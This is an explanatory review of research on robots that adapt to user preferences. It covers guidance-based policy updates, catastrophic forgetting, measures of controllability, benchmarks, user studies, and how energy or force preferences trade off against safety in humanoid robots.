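Across five preferences on these three simulated tasks, ReStruct completed the task in the preferred way in 70.9% of runs. The best alternative, a simpler policy with a filter that discards unwanted trajectories, averaged 39%. π0.5 averaged 34% with the preference in its prompt, but it is a weak baseline, since Li and colleagues found that it mostly ignores preferences it was never trained on.

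On a real robot, ReStruct's success rate averaged 92.5% over five preferences. In the demonstrations for one task, each coloured can went in the bowl of the same colour, but the preference asked for a different pairing, such as the red can in the blue bowl. ReStruct succeeded in all 32 trials and π0.5 in 44%. In another simulated test, the robot had to perform five skills in a requested order. ReStruct completed the whole sequence 86% of the time on average over four orders, compared with 68% for a policy fine-tuned on examples of the order.

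The can result combines behaviours the robot had already learned, picking up every can and reaching every bowl. Pan and colleagues limit their claims to demonstrated behaviours and new combinations of them. The controller cannot leave the range of the stored actions, so no preference could make the arm move faster than the fastest action stored for that transition. The language model may also write the wrong formula, and the robot will then reliably follow the wrong rule. Engineers who want to steer an existing policy this way must first convert it to the two-layer form, which somewhat reduces its performance.

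### Learning from the user's favourite rollouts

If a user wants the mug carried higher than in any demonstration, the policy must be able to change. *PrefPI* (September 2026) changes it in repeated rounds.

1. The robot performs the task, typically 30 to 50 times.

2. The user picks the best rollouts. In the experiments these were the top 40%.

3. One network learns two modes, or *branches*. The preferred branch imitates the user's recent picks, and the general branch imitates every successful rollout so far. A marker in the prompt switches between them.

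4. The software exaggerates the difference between the two branches, as π0.7 does with and without its labels. The result is the policy for the next round.

The last step is called *classifier-free guidance*. In an idealised form, the probability of a rollout τ becomes

p_w(τ) ∝ p(τ) · (p⁺(τ) / p(τ))^w

where p is its probability under the general branch and p⁺ under the preferred branch. The exponent w is the strength of the guidance here, and has nothing to do with preference weights.

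Suppose the robot carries a mug 30 times: 18 at a height of 10 cm, 9 at 12 cm and 3 at 14 cm. The user prefers the mug to be carried higher but chooses a little carelessly, and picks three rollouts at 10 cm, four at 12 cm and three at 14 cm.

| Height | p | p⁺ | Guided, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 12 cm | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| 14 cm | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

For 14 cm, the formula gives 0.1 × (0.3/0.1)² = 0.9. The other two heights give 0.15 and 0.53, and dividing all three values by their total, 1.58, produces the last column. The average height rises from 11 cm to about 13 cm. Imitating the picks (w = 1) would raise it to 12 cm.

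No value of w makes the robot carry the mug at 16 cm in this example, because that height has a probability of zero and the formula leaves it at zero. Any new behaviour has to come from the way the network generalizes. A network learns a smoother distribution than the three separate heights in the example, which gives a little probability to heights it has never seen. If both branches produced normally distributed heights with the same spread, averaging 11 cm and 12 cm, then guidance at w = 5 would move the average to 16 cm. *PrefPI* uses w = 5 with π0.5. In the form given earlier for π0.7, that is a β of 4, about twice the largest value π0.7's engineers used.

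Some attempts at 16 cm will fail. The successful ones join the training data, and the user's next picks start from a higher range. *PrefPI* proves that, in the idealised case, stronger guidance never lowers the user's expected satisfaction. The proof assumes the general branch exactly copies the current policy, but in practice that branch learns from the successes of all rounds. The proof also covers only how well a rollout fits the preference, so it does not guarantee that the robot will still complete the task.

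The task on a real arm was to put a cube on a plate. π0.5 never succeeded without further training, so the team first taught it with 100 demonstrations. For a preference about height, three rounds of 50 rollouts then raised the cube's maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm, and three more rounds added only 0.6 cm. For a preference about speed, 150 rollouts cut the time per run from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. For a third preference, about throwing, the robot learned to throw the cube about 4.5 times as far. The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds. The 150 rollouts for speed would take between 27 and 50 minutes of robot time, before counting resets and training, which is plausible for an engineer but a lot to ask of someone at home.

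In simulation, updating the policy reduced success more. Execution became 25–38% faster, a bowl rose 65% higher, and a plate travelled 106% farther in the preferred direction. In most experiments, success stayed above 90% through the first half of the change. Beyond that, *PrefPI* reports a "20%–30% decrease" in success, without specifying whether this means percentage points or a share of the original rate. The two readings differ little when the starting rate is above 90%, and under either one the robot would fail roughly one run in four or more.

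*PrefPI* was not the best method on every task. On the task with the 1.90 cm detour, FDPP, which trains a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning, produced a larger detour and succeeded more often. *PrefPI*'s success rate there fell to about 30%. But FDPP learned from about twice as many rollouts, with the same number of preference labels, and it did worse than *PrefPI* on the other two tasks of this kind. When the preferred behaviour was already common, simply imitating the preferred rollouts worked slightly better than *PrefPI* on two of three tasks.

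The detour task was hard because the initial rollouts were nearly identical, which gave the user little to choose between. To test this, the team trained two versions of π0.5 on 100 demonstrations each. Carrying heights centred on 15 cm in both sets, but ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one and only from 14 to 16 cm in the other. After the updates, the policy trained on the wider range reached about 24 cm with over 85% success, while the other reached about 20 cm and succeeded only about half the time. This gives developers a good reason to vary the original demonstrations if they want users to be able to adapt the robot later.

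It is less clear how well the method works for preferences that are hard to measure. Software ranked the simulated rollouts by height, distance or time, and those rankings are more consistent than a person's judgments of whether a movement looks polite.

### When an update erases the original skill

New training can overwrite old skills because both depend on the same parameters, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports that a VLA trained on expert demonstrations of several new tasks succeeded at those tasks 93% of the time, but its success rate on earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, and to zero on six of them. In another test, 30 demonstrations of picking up a green cube were enough to make a policy rely more on the images and less on the instruction. This would be especially damaging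 for a preference-conditioned policy, because the preference may be part of the instruction.

One remedy for forgetting, used in that work, is to have the original policy generate demonstrations of its earlier tasks and to train on these along with the new demonstrations. The general branch in *PrefPI* similarly trains on all past successes. According to Nguyen and colleagues, reinforcement learning on a policy's own rollouts also causes less forgetting than imitation of new demonstrations.

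Forgetting can also begin in the reward model, before the policy changes. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) call this *catastrophic reward forgetting* in *FLoRA*. They started with a simulated arm that could close a drawer and a reward model that scored this well, then added 200 comparisons from a scripted user who wanted the arm to approach from the right. Both options in each comparison were about closing the drawer, so the choices carried almost no information about why closing it mattered. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reward model gave high rewards only to a narrow set of situations. A policy trained on those rewards learned to avoid the left side but could end up pushing the table instead of the drawer.

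Their remedy is to freeze the reward model and train a small addition to each layer:

output = Wx + BAx

W is the layer's original table of numbers. With 256 inputs and 256 outputs, it has 65,536 entries. B is a 256 × 16 table and A is a 16 × 256 table, so together they have 8,192 entries, an eighth as many. This *low-rank* addition can express only a limited range of changes, which makes it harder for a few comparisons to distort the whole model. B starts at zero, so the rewards are unchanged at first. Keeping the addition separate should also make it easier to remove one user's corrections later.

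The tests covered six simulated tasks with two amounts of feedback each. In all 12 cases, the low-rank version kept more of the original return than full fine-tuning did. It also matched the new style better in eight of them, so protecting the old skill did not usually weaken the match to the user's preference.

Marta and colleagues then trained Spot, the four-legged robot, to follow a person while staying on one side of them. The table shows the results of 20 runs with each method. SURF is an earlier method that generates extra training data from the comparisons.

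| | Low-rank addition | SURF | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 65% | 75% | 10% |
| Near-collisions | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Final distance from the goal | 0.59 m | 1.13 m | 0.61 m |

SURF had the highest success rate, but it beat the low-rank version by only two runs. Spot's built-in collision avoidance intervened far more often with SURF, which matters more for a robot walking next to someone. No method fully closed a real drawer, because its spring behaved differently from the simulated one. A program answered all the preference comparisons in these experiments.

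A low-rank addition protects the reward model, but the policy still retrains on the new rewards. *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead freezes the policy, which supplies the task skill. A second network then adjusts each action to the user's personal style before the robot carries it out.

To train this network, the software samples ten actions from the frozen policy in each situation and ranks them by probability. One loss is meant to keep each adjusted action close to the original, but as printed, it is constant whenever the squared distance between the two is below 1, so it doesn't limit adjustments within that distance. Another loss encourages adjustments that make the actions' ranking under the user's reward model match their ranking under the policy, so that the policy's most probable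 action, once adjusted, is also the one the user would prefer.

The team tested the method on simulated feeding, drinking and scratching an itch, each with a neutral, a cautious and an impatient user. Scripted users answered 5,000 comparisons per case. The second network reduced success by 2 to 8 percentage points compared with the original policy, while fine-tuning the policy directly on the user's reward model reduced it by 11 to 22 points. With a cautious user, for example, the original policy fed the person successfully in 90% of runs, the adjusted one in 83% and the fine-tuned one in 69%. The second network also earned a higher preference reward in eight of the nine cases. A policy trained almost from scratch on the same feedback succeeded in only 21–42% of runs, because it had to learn the task as well as the preference.

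Eight people each answered 200 comparisons and then tried the feeding robot. They rated the fine-tuned policy as more personal than the original but no more satisfying. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in satisfaction to lost skill. For example, the robot might slow down for a cautious user but then stop with the spoon too far from their mouth. Participants rated the version with the frozen policy significantly higher on both personalization and satisfaction. The study was small, and the robot could use each participant's feedback only after a separate round of training in simulation.

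## Does changing the preference change the right behaviour?

Suppose an engineer wires the tea robot's preference input backwards. With a weight of 0.9 on speed, the robot crawls, scoring 0 on speed and 10 on gentleness. With a weight of 0.1, it rushes, scoring 10 on speed and 0 on gentleness. The robot covers the same trade-offs as a correctly wired one, so its hypervolume is identical. But a hurried user who sets the speed weight to 0.9 gets a trip that scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 by their own preferences, when the robot could have scored 9.

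*Expected utility*, another common measure, can also miss this fault. It usually averages the scores of the best behaviour in the set for each weighting, so the robot gets 9 for the hurried user. This assumes that the input always selects the right behaviour. *Controllability* is how reliably a change in the preference input produces the intended change in behaviour. Measuring it requires pairing each input with the behaviour it actually produced.

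### Good scores from agents that ignore the preference

*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* demonstrates the problem in versions of Snake, Tetris and a team battle game, each with three objectives. One agent received preference weights, while two others, including one trained with ordinary PPO, did not.

The PPO agent had a higher hypervolume than the agent with a preference input in both the battle game (1.33 against 0.37) and Snake (1.17 against 1.02). It also had the higher expected utility in both games. The PPO agent played better overall, which also raises hypervolume. The agent with a preference input had the largest hypervolume only in Tetris.

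The study proposes the same rank correlation between weight and return that PROMO uses, calculated separately for each objective. In Tetris, the three correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.87. In Snake, the correlation was 0.96 for the objective about dying but −0.66 for one about corpses, so putting more weight on corpses tended to lower the return on them. The three Snake correlations average about 0.05, which would hide both the excellent control over dying and the reversed effect for corpses.

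### Responsiveness, leakage and selectivity

A rank correlation shows whether behaviour changes in the right direction, but not how much it changes or what else changes with it. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures all three on simulated humanoids with five style preferences: low energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness.

They raise the weight on one style from 0.05 to 0.95 in 15 evenly spaced settings and split the remaining weight equally among the other four styles. At each setting, they record an average score between 0 and 1 for every style. They compute four measures from these scores.

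- *Responsiveness* is the average slope of a style's score as its own weight rises. If the arm-swing score goes from 0.20 to 0.65 while the weight rises by 0.9, responsiveness is 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5.
- *Leakage* is the average size of the slopes of the other four scores during the same sweep, ignoring their signs.
- *Selectivity* is the mean responsiveness divided by the mean leakage. One of their policies has a responsiveness of 0.454 and a leakage of 0.285, so its selectivity is 0.454 / 0.285, or about 1.6. Raising a weight moves the intended style about 1.6 times as much as it moves each of the others, on average.
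- *Rank accuracy* is the share of all 105 pairs of settings in which the higher weight brought the higher score. Pure noise would get about 50%.

These measures don't capture how scores change between the lowest and highest settings. Because the settings are evenly spaced, the intermediate scores cancel out of the average slope, so it depends only on the scores at the two ends. A policy that improves smoothly can therefore have the same responsiveness as one that jumps once, halfway along. Similarly, leakage is zero if another style's score rises and then returns to its starting value.

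Leakage also includes some changes that the user asked for. The weights sum to one, so raising one from 0.05 to 0.95 lowers each of the others from about 0.24 to 0.01, and the other styles should decline somewhat as a result. The styles are also physically linked, since lifting the feet higher takes energy. Zero leakage is therefore unrealistic, and the measure works best for comparing policies trained on the same objectives.

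### Where to combine the objectives

Training has to combine several objectives into a single update to the network's parameters. Huang and colleagues tested four points at which to combine them.

The earliest is the *reward*. At every step, the software adds up the weighted rewards, one critic predicts the return on the total, and the rest of the algorithm is ordinary PPO.

*AMOR* and PROMO use a separate critic for each objective and combine the objectives' *advantages*. In the earlier example, the burst of acceleration had advantages of +2 for speed and −1 for gentleness, giving a weighted sum of +1.1.

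Combining at the *loss* applies PPO's limit on policy changes to each objective separately, then adds the results. Suppose training has already made the burst 30% more likely, past a limit of 20%. With a combined advantage of +1.1, PPO would stop raising the burst's probability. With separate limits, only the speed term stops, and the gentleness term still pushes the probability back down.

The latest point is the *gradient*, the change to the parameters that would improve each objective. A method called PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that directly opposes another. In a network with two parameters, if the gradient for speed is (1, 1) and the one for gentleness is (−1, 0), PCGrad changes the speed gradient to (0, 1). It corrects the gentleness gradient in the same way, then adds the two together.

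The main experiment used a simulated G1 humanoid in the ProtoMotions framework. A fixed-weight reward, separate from the five styles, kept the robot walking at the commanded speed and heading. The team trained three policies with each method, each for 1.2 billion steps.

| Objectives combined at | Hypervolume | Responsiveness | Leakage | Selectivity | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.316 | 0.454 | 0.285 | 1.61 | 85% |
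| Advantage | 0.109 | 0.232 | 0.108 | 2.16 | 81% |
| Loss | 0.103 | 0.225 | 0.112 | 2.04 | 79% |
| Gradient | 0.104 | 0.233 | 0.114 | 2.07 | 80% |

Combining at the reward gave about three times the hypervolume and twice the responsiveness of the other methods, but at least 2.5 times the leakage. It also followed the walking commands better, with a task score of 0.76 against roughly 0.4 for the others. Fall rates were similar, at 7% to 8%.

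Huang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between range and precision. But the results for individual styles suggest that the policy that combined objectives at the advantage leaked little partly because two of its five controls did almost nothing. Its responsiveness was only 0.040 for energy and 0.009 for smoothness, and its rank accuracy for smoothness was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

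Combining at the reward made the energy and smoothness controls work, but they also changed other styles. Turning up smoothness changed the average other style more than twice as much as it changed smoothness (0.375 against 0.165). Leakage exceeded responsiveness for both controls with all four methods. Overall selectivity stays above 1 because other styles, especially foot clearance, respond strongly.

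It is also unclear why the methods differ so much. An advantage is a sum of rewards and critic predictions, so with perfect critics, combining the objectives in the reward or in the advantage would produce the same update. The threefold gap in hypervolume presumably comes from how well the critics learn or from other implementation details.

Results from a second framework make that possibility worth taking seriously. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison, without PCGrad, in MimicKit, which has a different humanoid and its own training code. Combining at the advantage gave the largest hypervolume (0.298) and combining at the reward the smallest (0.238), reversing the earlier ranking. Responsiveness (0.49 to 0.51) and task scores were nearly equal. Combining at the reward still had the most leakage, at 0.402 against 0.350 for the advantage and 0.352 for the loss. The same pattern in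 hypervolume and leakage held when the humanoid had to follow changing directions.

For these humanoids, combining later seems to reduce leakage, though much less in MimicKit than in ProtoMotions. This pattern did not fully hold in a driving simulator with nine preferences, where combining at the advantage leaked the most. All three driving policies responded weakly. The best had a responsiveness of 0.026 and a leakage of 0.025, so changing a preference affected the average unrelated objective about as much as the intended one.

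The paper also uses hypervolume in a way that conflicts with its own argument. It says that a policy that ignored preferences and scored about 0.5 on every style would have a hypervolume of 0.5⁵, or 0.03, and takes the higher values in its table as evidence that all its policies respond to preferences. But a policy that ignored preferences and scored 0.8 on every style would reach 0.33, higher than any policy in the table, so the sweeps are much better evidence.

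### Do VLAs follow the words?

A VLA usually receives a preference as text, so there is no numerical weight to vary. Researchers instead check whether each run followed the text. Task success alone is a poor measure of this. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained on camera images without instructions completed 44.6% of a set of simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions.

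LIBERO-PeRM, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, scores task success and preference satisfaction separately. It has 312 tasks, each of which combines a job in a particular scene with a preference or with none, and about 40,800 demonstrations. Its 37 preferences are of three kinds:

- 8 concern motion, such as moving higher or keeping away from the stove.
- 14 concern skills, such as grasping by the handle or throwing an object instead of placing it.
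- 15 are user profiles, such as preferring dairy products or bigger objects.

Each run gets a mark of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1 for how well it satisfied the preference. Software measures speed and distance from the recorded movement, a vision-language model checks images for details such as the grip, and the choice of objects settles the user profiles. A failed task gets zero, whatever its style:

satisfaction = (1/N) Σ success × mark

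Suppose a robot completes the task in eight of ten runs. Four of those eight get a mark of 1 and the other four get 1/4. Task success is 80%, but satisfaction is (4 × 1 + 4 × 1/4) / 10 = 50%.

The scores of about 25% that π0.5 earned for motion and skills before any training on preferences are a quarter of its success rates, as if every successful run had received a mark of 1/4. Other policies ignored preferences even more completely. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, completed 64% of the tasks with a skill preference but scored 3.2% for satisfaction. (The paper also gives π0.5 an overall satisfaction of 37.9%, which cannot be an average of the three groups because it is higher than all of them.)

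Fine-tuning helped a great deal. Li and colleagues trained low-rank adapters for π0.5 in three ways: on preference demonstrations alone, on a mixture of preference and ordinary demonstrations, and on ordinary demonstrations followed by preference demonstrations.

| | Preferences only | Mixture | Ordinary, then preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, all preferences | 82.5% | 84.5% | 74.7% |
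| Satisfaction, motion preferences | 85.4% | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Satisfaction, preference implied by context | 42.6% | 70.1% | 68.3% |
| Task success with no preference | not reported | 91.0% | 52.3% |

In the third row, the prompt hints at the preference or works it into the request. One prompt mentions that a mug has just come out of the microwave and is too hot to touch, so the robot should take it by the handle. The mixture handled such prompts far better than training on preferences alone and kept most of the robot's ability to do ordinary tasks, but it was worse at motion preferences.

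### New rooms, combined wishes and conflicts

These results come from scenes like those in training. When the researchers rearranged the scene but kept the task and preference the same, the success rate of the policy trained on preferences alone fell from 85% to 37%, and its satisfaction rate fell from 82% to 28%. Most of the drop in satisfaction came from failing the task. The average satisfaction score of successful runs (satisfaction divided by success) fell less sharply, from 0.97 to 0.76.

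More varied data helped with this. With the total fixed at 2,250 demonstrations, spreading them over more layouts worked better than recording more in each. Adding demonstrations of the same tasks without a preference also helped, probably because they made it clearer what the preference text changes.

Combining preferences was harder. After learning two preferences separately, the policy completed the task and satisfied both in 25% of runs, compared with 58% on the conditions it had trained on. A policy trained on preference A alone and on A and B together completed 37.5% of the tasks when given only B, but scored zero for satisfying B. It may have learned the pair as a single instruction. This would matter in a home when someone who usually makes two requests together makes only one of them.

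Li and colleagues also gave the policy preferences that contradict each other. Satisfaction fell from 63% to 48%, even though they scored each run by whichever preference it satisfied better. The policy did not clearly favour either preference. When a preference contradicted the task, the policy followed the task in 33% of runs, the preference in 29%, and neither in 37.5%. A person would probably ask which request to drop, but the benchmark does not test whether a robot recognises a conflict or asks about it.

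### Losing a preference while learning a new task

A policy that follows preferences well can stop doing so when it learns another task. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* with pairs of opposite preferences, such as grasping an object low or high. A policy that ignores the requested preference still satisfies it about half the time, so a score of 50% means the request has no effect on the policy's behaviour.

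One policy had learned to follow requests about grasp height on several tasks. On a new task, it followed the requested height in 88% of runs and completed the task in 85%. The team then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of the new task that showed both grasps but had no preference labels. Task success rose to 95%, but preference following fell to 50%, a loss that measuring task success alone would have missed.

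To fix this, they train the model to recognise preferences as well as follow them. Before fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the model labels each new demonstration, for instance as a low grasp. With those labels in the prompts, the policy kept 95% success and followed the preference in 90% of runs. Randomly shuffling the labels reduced the preference-following rate to 55%, so the improvement depends on matching each label to the right movement. When every demonstration had a correct label, the rate reached 96%.

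In simulation, the method raised preference following from 59.4% to 83.8% across five kinds of preference, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives 84.8%). On a real arm, a preference about clearance transferred from carrying objects to pushing a bowl, and a preference for direct or bank shots transferred from air hockey to billiards. The robot followed the request in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 after ordinary fine-tuning. Task success was nearly the same, at 38 and 36 trials respectively.

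Hong and colleagues also combined two preferences, and the robot followed both in 94% of simulated runs. Every combination appeared in the training demonstrations, unlike in LIBERO-PeRM's harder test. The two benchmarks use different robots and tasks, but the contrast suggests that developers should demonstrate important combinations rather than rely on a policy to infer them.

### What happens when people use the controls

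In the tests above, software supplies the preference, which nearly always stays the same until the run ends. LIBERO-PeRM leaves out preferences that a robot would have to infer from a user's past behaviour. Fifteen people rated its demonstrations 9.1 out of 10 for resembling human movement, but nobody tried to get a robot to do what they wanted. The controllability study does change the weights halfway through a game of Tetris, from dropping pieces quickly and making combos to rotating pieces, and the agent soon rotated them much more often. However, the study shows only one such game and doesn't measure how reliably the switch works.

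User studies instead measure how easily people can find the behaviour they want. In *PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, 2024), 14 people used a slider to set how far a real robot arm stayed from them. They practised with a simulated preview on two tasks, handing over a plate and placing a cup. They then had to reach a target distance without a preview while the robot poured coffee.

*PECAN* trains its slider so that the same position means a similar distance in every task and moving it one way keeps changing the distance in the same direction. Participants needed significantly fewer attempts with *PECAN* than with an earlier method, and 11 of the 14 preferred it. Five complained that the earlier method's slider was inconsistent across tasks. The sweeps by Huang and colleagues would not detect this fault because they test one task at a time. The final errors in distance did not differ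 significantly between the two methods, so *PECAN* mainly reduced participants' effort.

People may also value control for its own sake. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained a partner for a cooking game with adjustable weights that let players encourage or discourage jobs such as putting onions in a pot. Players rated the partner as more effective and more enjoyable when they could set its behaviour directly. This was a video game, so the result is weak evidence of how people would feel about a robot moving near them.

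Users' ratings cannot replace measurements of the robot's behaviour. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024) asked 14 people how easily they could get the robot to do what they wanted and, separately, how much it seemed to change in response to them. A policy might score well on the second question even if adjusting a preference changes the wrong behaviour, because users would still see the robot change.

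People can feel in control of a robot without using a control. In *Control Without Control* (2026), a feeding robot held back while people were chewing or talking, and they felt that it moved only when they were ready, although they never told it to wait. Participants also sometimes gave conflicting reasons for liking an adaptive robot. One preferred it because it was "much faster", and another because it "moved slower, like I wanted".

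## Can a user's preference make the robot less safe?

A user's preference can make the robot less safe even when the policy follows it exactly. For example, a robot that saves energy at its user's request may be easier to knock over. A robot can also become less safe if it misjudges what the user wants or receives an input that its training did not cover. The clearest measurements come from cases where the robot followed the preference correctly.

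### Saving energy and falling over

*PCHC* trains a Unitree G1 humanoid to get up after lying face down. The user sets one weight for saving energy and another for robustness, which rewards the robot for moving as little as possible when something pushes it. A third term rewards the task itself, getting up and standing, and stays the same for every user. Training combines the advantages of the three:

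combined advantage = λ₁ · energy saving + λ₂ · robustness + task

The policy contains five networks, called *experts*, and blends their outputs. Each expert has a fixed position x on a line from robustness to energy saving: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The preference determines each expert's share of the blend through the formula for a Beta distribution:

share ∝ x^(α − 1) · (1 − x)^(β − 1), where α = α₀ + s · λ₁ and β = β₀ + s · λ₂

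Suppose α₀ and β₀ are 1 and s is 4. Equal weights give the middle expert 47% of the blend and its two neighbours 26% each. With all the weight on energy saving, the expert at 1 gets 72% and the one at 0.75 gets 23%. Similar preferences therefore produce similar blends. Compared with a version that learned the shares, this formula raised hypervolume by about 3% for getting up and from 0.14 to 0.20 for walking. As described, the method handles only two adjustable objectives.

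The team tested each of five settings on 1,000 simulated robots. The baseline, HoST, is an earlier method that teaches robots to get up using fixed reward weights.

| Weights (energy saving, robustness) | Average energy | Shift after mild pushes | Stayed up under strong pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 666 J | 0.75 m | 96.6% |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 583 J | 1.12 m | 92.0% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 518 J | 1.62 m | 75.7% |
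| 0.75, 0.25 | 481 J | 1.73 m | 68.0% |
| 1, 0 | 463 J | 1.82 m | 62.2% |
| HoST | 550 J | 1.69 m | 69.2% |

Moving all the weight from robustness to energy saving cuts energy use by 30%, but raises the share of robots that fall under strong pushes from 3.4% to 37.8%. These rates don't measure how often the robot would fall in ordinary use.

Success falls least per joule saved when the first quarter of the weight moves to energy saving, which saves 83 J and lowers success by 4.6 percentage points. Moving the last quarter saves only 17 J and lowers success by 5.7 points, about six times as much per joule.

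Most of the saving seems to come from standing with less effort. Average energy while standing drops from 647 to 417 J, but while getting up it drops only from 790 to 743 J. (The overall figures in the table lie between these values, so they appear to be averages over time and not the total for a run.)

*PCHC* claims that several of its settings beat HoST on both energy and robustness. In the table, only the equal-weight setting does. Even that setting uses slightly more energy than HoST in each phase, but its overall average energy use is lower, probably because the robot spends a smaller share of its time getting up.

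The falls seem to result from the weights themselves rather than from poor training at the extreme settings. In the same study, separate policies, each trained with one fixed weighting, performed about as well as the adjustable policy at the same weights.

The walking version of the policy has a similar trade-off between long strides and robustness. With all the weight on stride length, the simulated robot took 0.79 m steps and strayed 0.85 m from its path. With all the weight on robustness, it took 0.42 m steps and strayed 0.23 m. A baseline with fixed weights took 0.59 m steps and strayed 0.46 m. The extra straying that comes with longer strides could matter in a narrow corridor.

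On a real G1, the energy-saving setting let the robot get up with relatively little torque, but it quickly lost its balance when pushed. With all the preference weight on robustness, it withstood the same pushes. The walking trials also matched the simulation. *PCHC* gives no trial counts or success rates for the hardware trials, so they support the direction of the effect but not its size.

### Has the user agreed to the risk?

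A user's preference can arguably make the robot less safe. The two weights sum to one, so setting energy saving to 1 sets robustness to 0. This may be a sensible choice in an empty warehouse, and the energy-saving robot is only 7 points worse under strong pushes than HoST, which doesn't let users choose.

The weights show the user the direction of the trade-off but not its size. Under strong pushes, a robot with equal weights falls about seven times as often as one with the most robust setting, even though equal weights sound like a moderate compromise. At home, the user may never see the weights. They might say "save the battery" and leave an app or a language model to choose the numbers. That user has asked for lower energy use but has arguably not agreed to more falls.

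To agree knowingly, the user would need to know the likely consequences. An app could show that a setting saves 12% of the energy but leads to about five more falls per 100 strong pushes. Those figures would have to come from conditions like the user's own, since a carpeted living room differs from a simulator. *PCHC* has no user study, so it provides no evidence of what people expect when they ask a robot to save energy. Even a well-informed user cannot accept the risk on behalf of a visitor.

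Sometimes a risky setting also fails to give the user what they asked for. In tests, Namura and colleagues' box-carrying robot often dropped its load when the preference weight for keeping the boxes in place was below 0.4. A drop ended the run, so these settings scored lower on walking as well as on carrying. They were all within the training range, and hiding them from the user would have removed 40% of that range without removing any setting useful for a whole trip.

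### When the preference is a force

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, trained a policy for the G1 that takes a force limit between 5 and 15 newtons as input. Their method treats the robot's shoulders, elbows and hands as if a spring and a damper pulled each one towards its place in the intended movement:

driving force = K_p · (target position − position) + K_d · (target velocity − velocity)

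K_p is the stiffness of the spring and K_d is the strength of the damping. If someone holds the arm away from its target, the spring's pull grows with the distance. The method therefore scales the force down to the limit τ:

limited force = driving force · min(1, τ / |driving force|)

If the spring model gives a force of 40 N and the limit is 10 N, the force is multiplied by 0.25, so the hand should pull with 10 N in the same direction. In training, simulated forces push and pull on the robot's arms, and the policy earns rewards for moving as the spring model predicts.

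The policy is trained to stay within the force limit, but it isn't guaranteed to do so. Training penalizes excessive force only when it is more than 10 N above the limit, so with a limit of 5 N, a force of 15 N brings no penalty. On the real robot, the force occasionally exceeded the limit by 1 to 3 N.

Lu and colleagues' policy was still much gentler than the two policies it was compared with. When someone pulled on the robot's wrist with a force gauge, their policy yielded at around its chosen limit, while the other two resisted with peak forces of 24.6 and 51.1 N. With a limit of 5 N, the robot could hold a balloon. Under the other policies, it squeezed the balloon until it lost its balance and dropped it.

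Nguyen and colleagues discuss this policy alongside the one from Leng and colleagues, which uses weights to balance following a joystick against yielding to a push. They argue that a wrong preference in such systems can affect safety as well as quality, because it changes how much force the robot applies. They don't measure this, but the figures from Lu and colleagues can be used to check part of the argument.

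A force of 15 N on a contact area of 0.25 cm² produces a pressure of 60 N/cm². That is half the pressure at which pain begins on the chest, according to limits Lu and colleagues cite from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work next to people. A hug spreads the force over about 16 cm², which reduces the pressure to between 0.3 and 0.9 N/cm². A strong hug from a child produces about 1.8 N/cm². So using 15 N for someone who wanted 5 N would probably be unpleasant at worst for a healthy adult, but it could be worse for someone with a broken rib.

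The pressure also depends on what the robot is holding. A pen tip with an area of 0.01 cm², pressed against someone with a force of 15 N, would exert a pressure of 1,500 N/cm², more than 12 times the pain limit for the chest. The input limits force regardless of the contact area.

A force limit that is too low can also be dangerous. Lu and colleagues recommend higher limits for helping people stand up, because the robot has to provide firm support. If the robot applied someone's preference for gentle hugs while they were leaning on its arm, the arm might give way. The robot therefore has to take into account what the person is doing as well as what they like.

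Yielding can also affect the robot's own balance, though the evidence is mixed. *CompliantBot* (2026) tested a classical controller with and without an added rule that made it give way to outside forces. The rule increased yielding, but fewer simulated robots completed a 20-second run under a 10 N pull. The paper's learned policy yielded more without this drop in completed runs.

Leng and colleagues did not find that a user's preference made the robot less safe. They pushed simulated robots in random directions for one second at a time, with 20 runs per setting. At 40 N, the robot stayed up in all 20 runs with full weight on yielding, 18 with full weight on the joystick, and 9 with a baseline that had not learned to yield. At 50 N, it stayed up in 10, 7 and 0 runs, respectively. The difference between the two preferences is too small to rely on, but both clearly did better than the baseline.

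### Wrong estimates and unfamiliar inputs

None of these studies measures how often a wrong estimate of a preference leads to an accident, but *PCHC*'s results show that some wrong estimates can be more dangerous than others. If a user wants full robustness but the robot infers equal weights, its chance of staying up under a strong push drops from 96.6% to 75.7%, and it may fall on someone. The opposite mistake makes the robot use 29% more energy, which drains its battery sooner.

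A robot that averages the candidate preferences weighs each mistake only by how much it matters to the user. It ignores harm to anyone else, so acting on the average can be too risky even if the robot assigns the right probability to each preference.

The robot's estimate of a user's preferences can also be out of date. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a robot gets no clear signal when those preferences change. In Sethuraman and colleagues' navigation system, new weights can arrive after the robot has passed the person they were meant to protect.

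Unfamiliar inputs are a separate problem because the policy may not follow them. Some of the falls that Mousa and colleagues saw near extreme weights may have happened because the robots correctly gave little weight to stability, and others because the weights were outside the training range. Training on the full range and repeating the test would help separate the two causes.

Lu and colleagues trained their policy only on force limits from 5 to 15 N, and they report no tests outside that range. A user who entered 2 N, hoping for an especially gentle hug, might get one no gentler than at 5 N.

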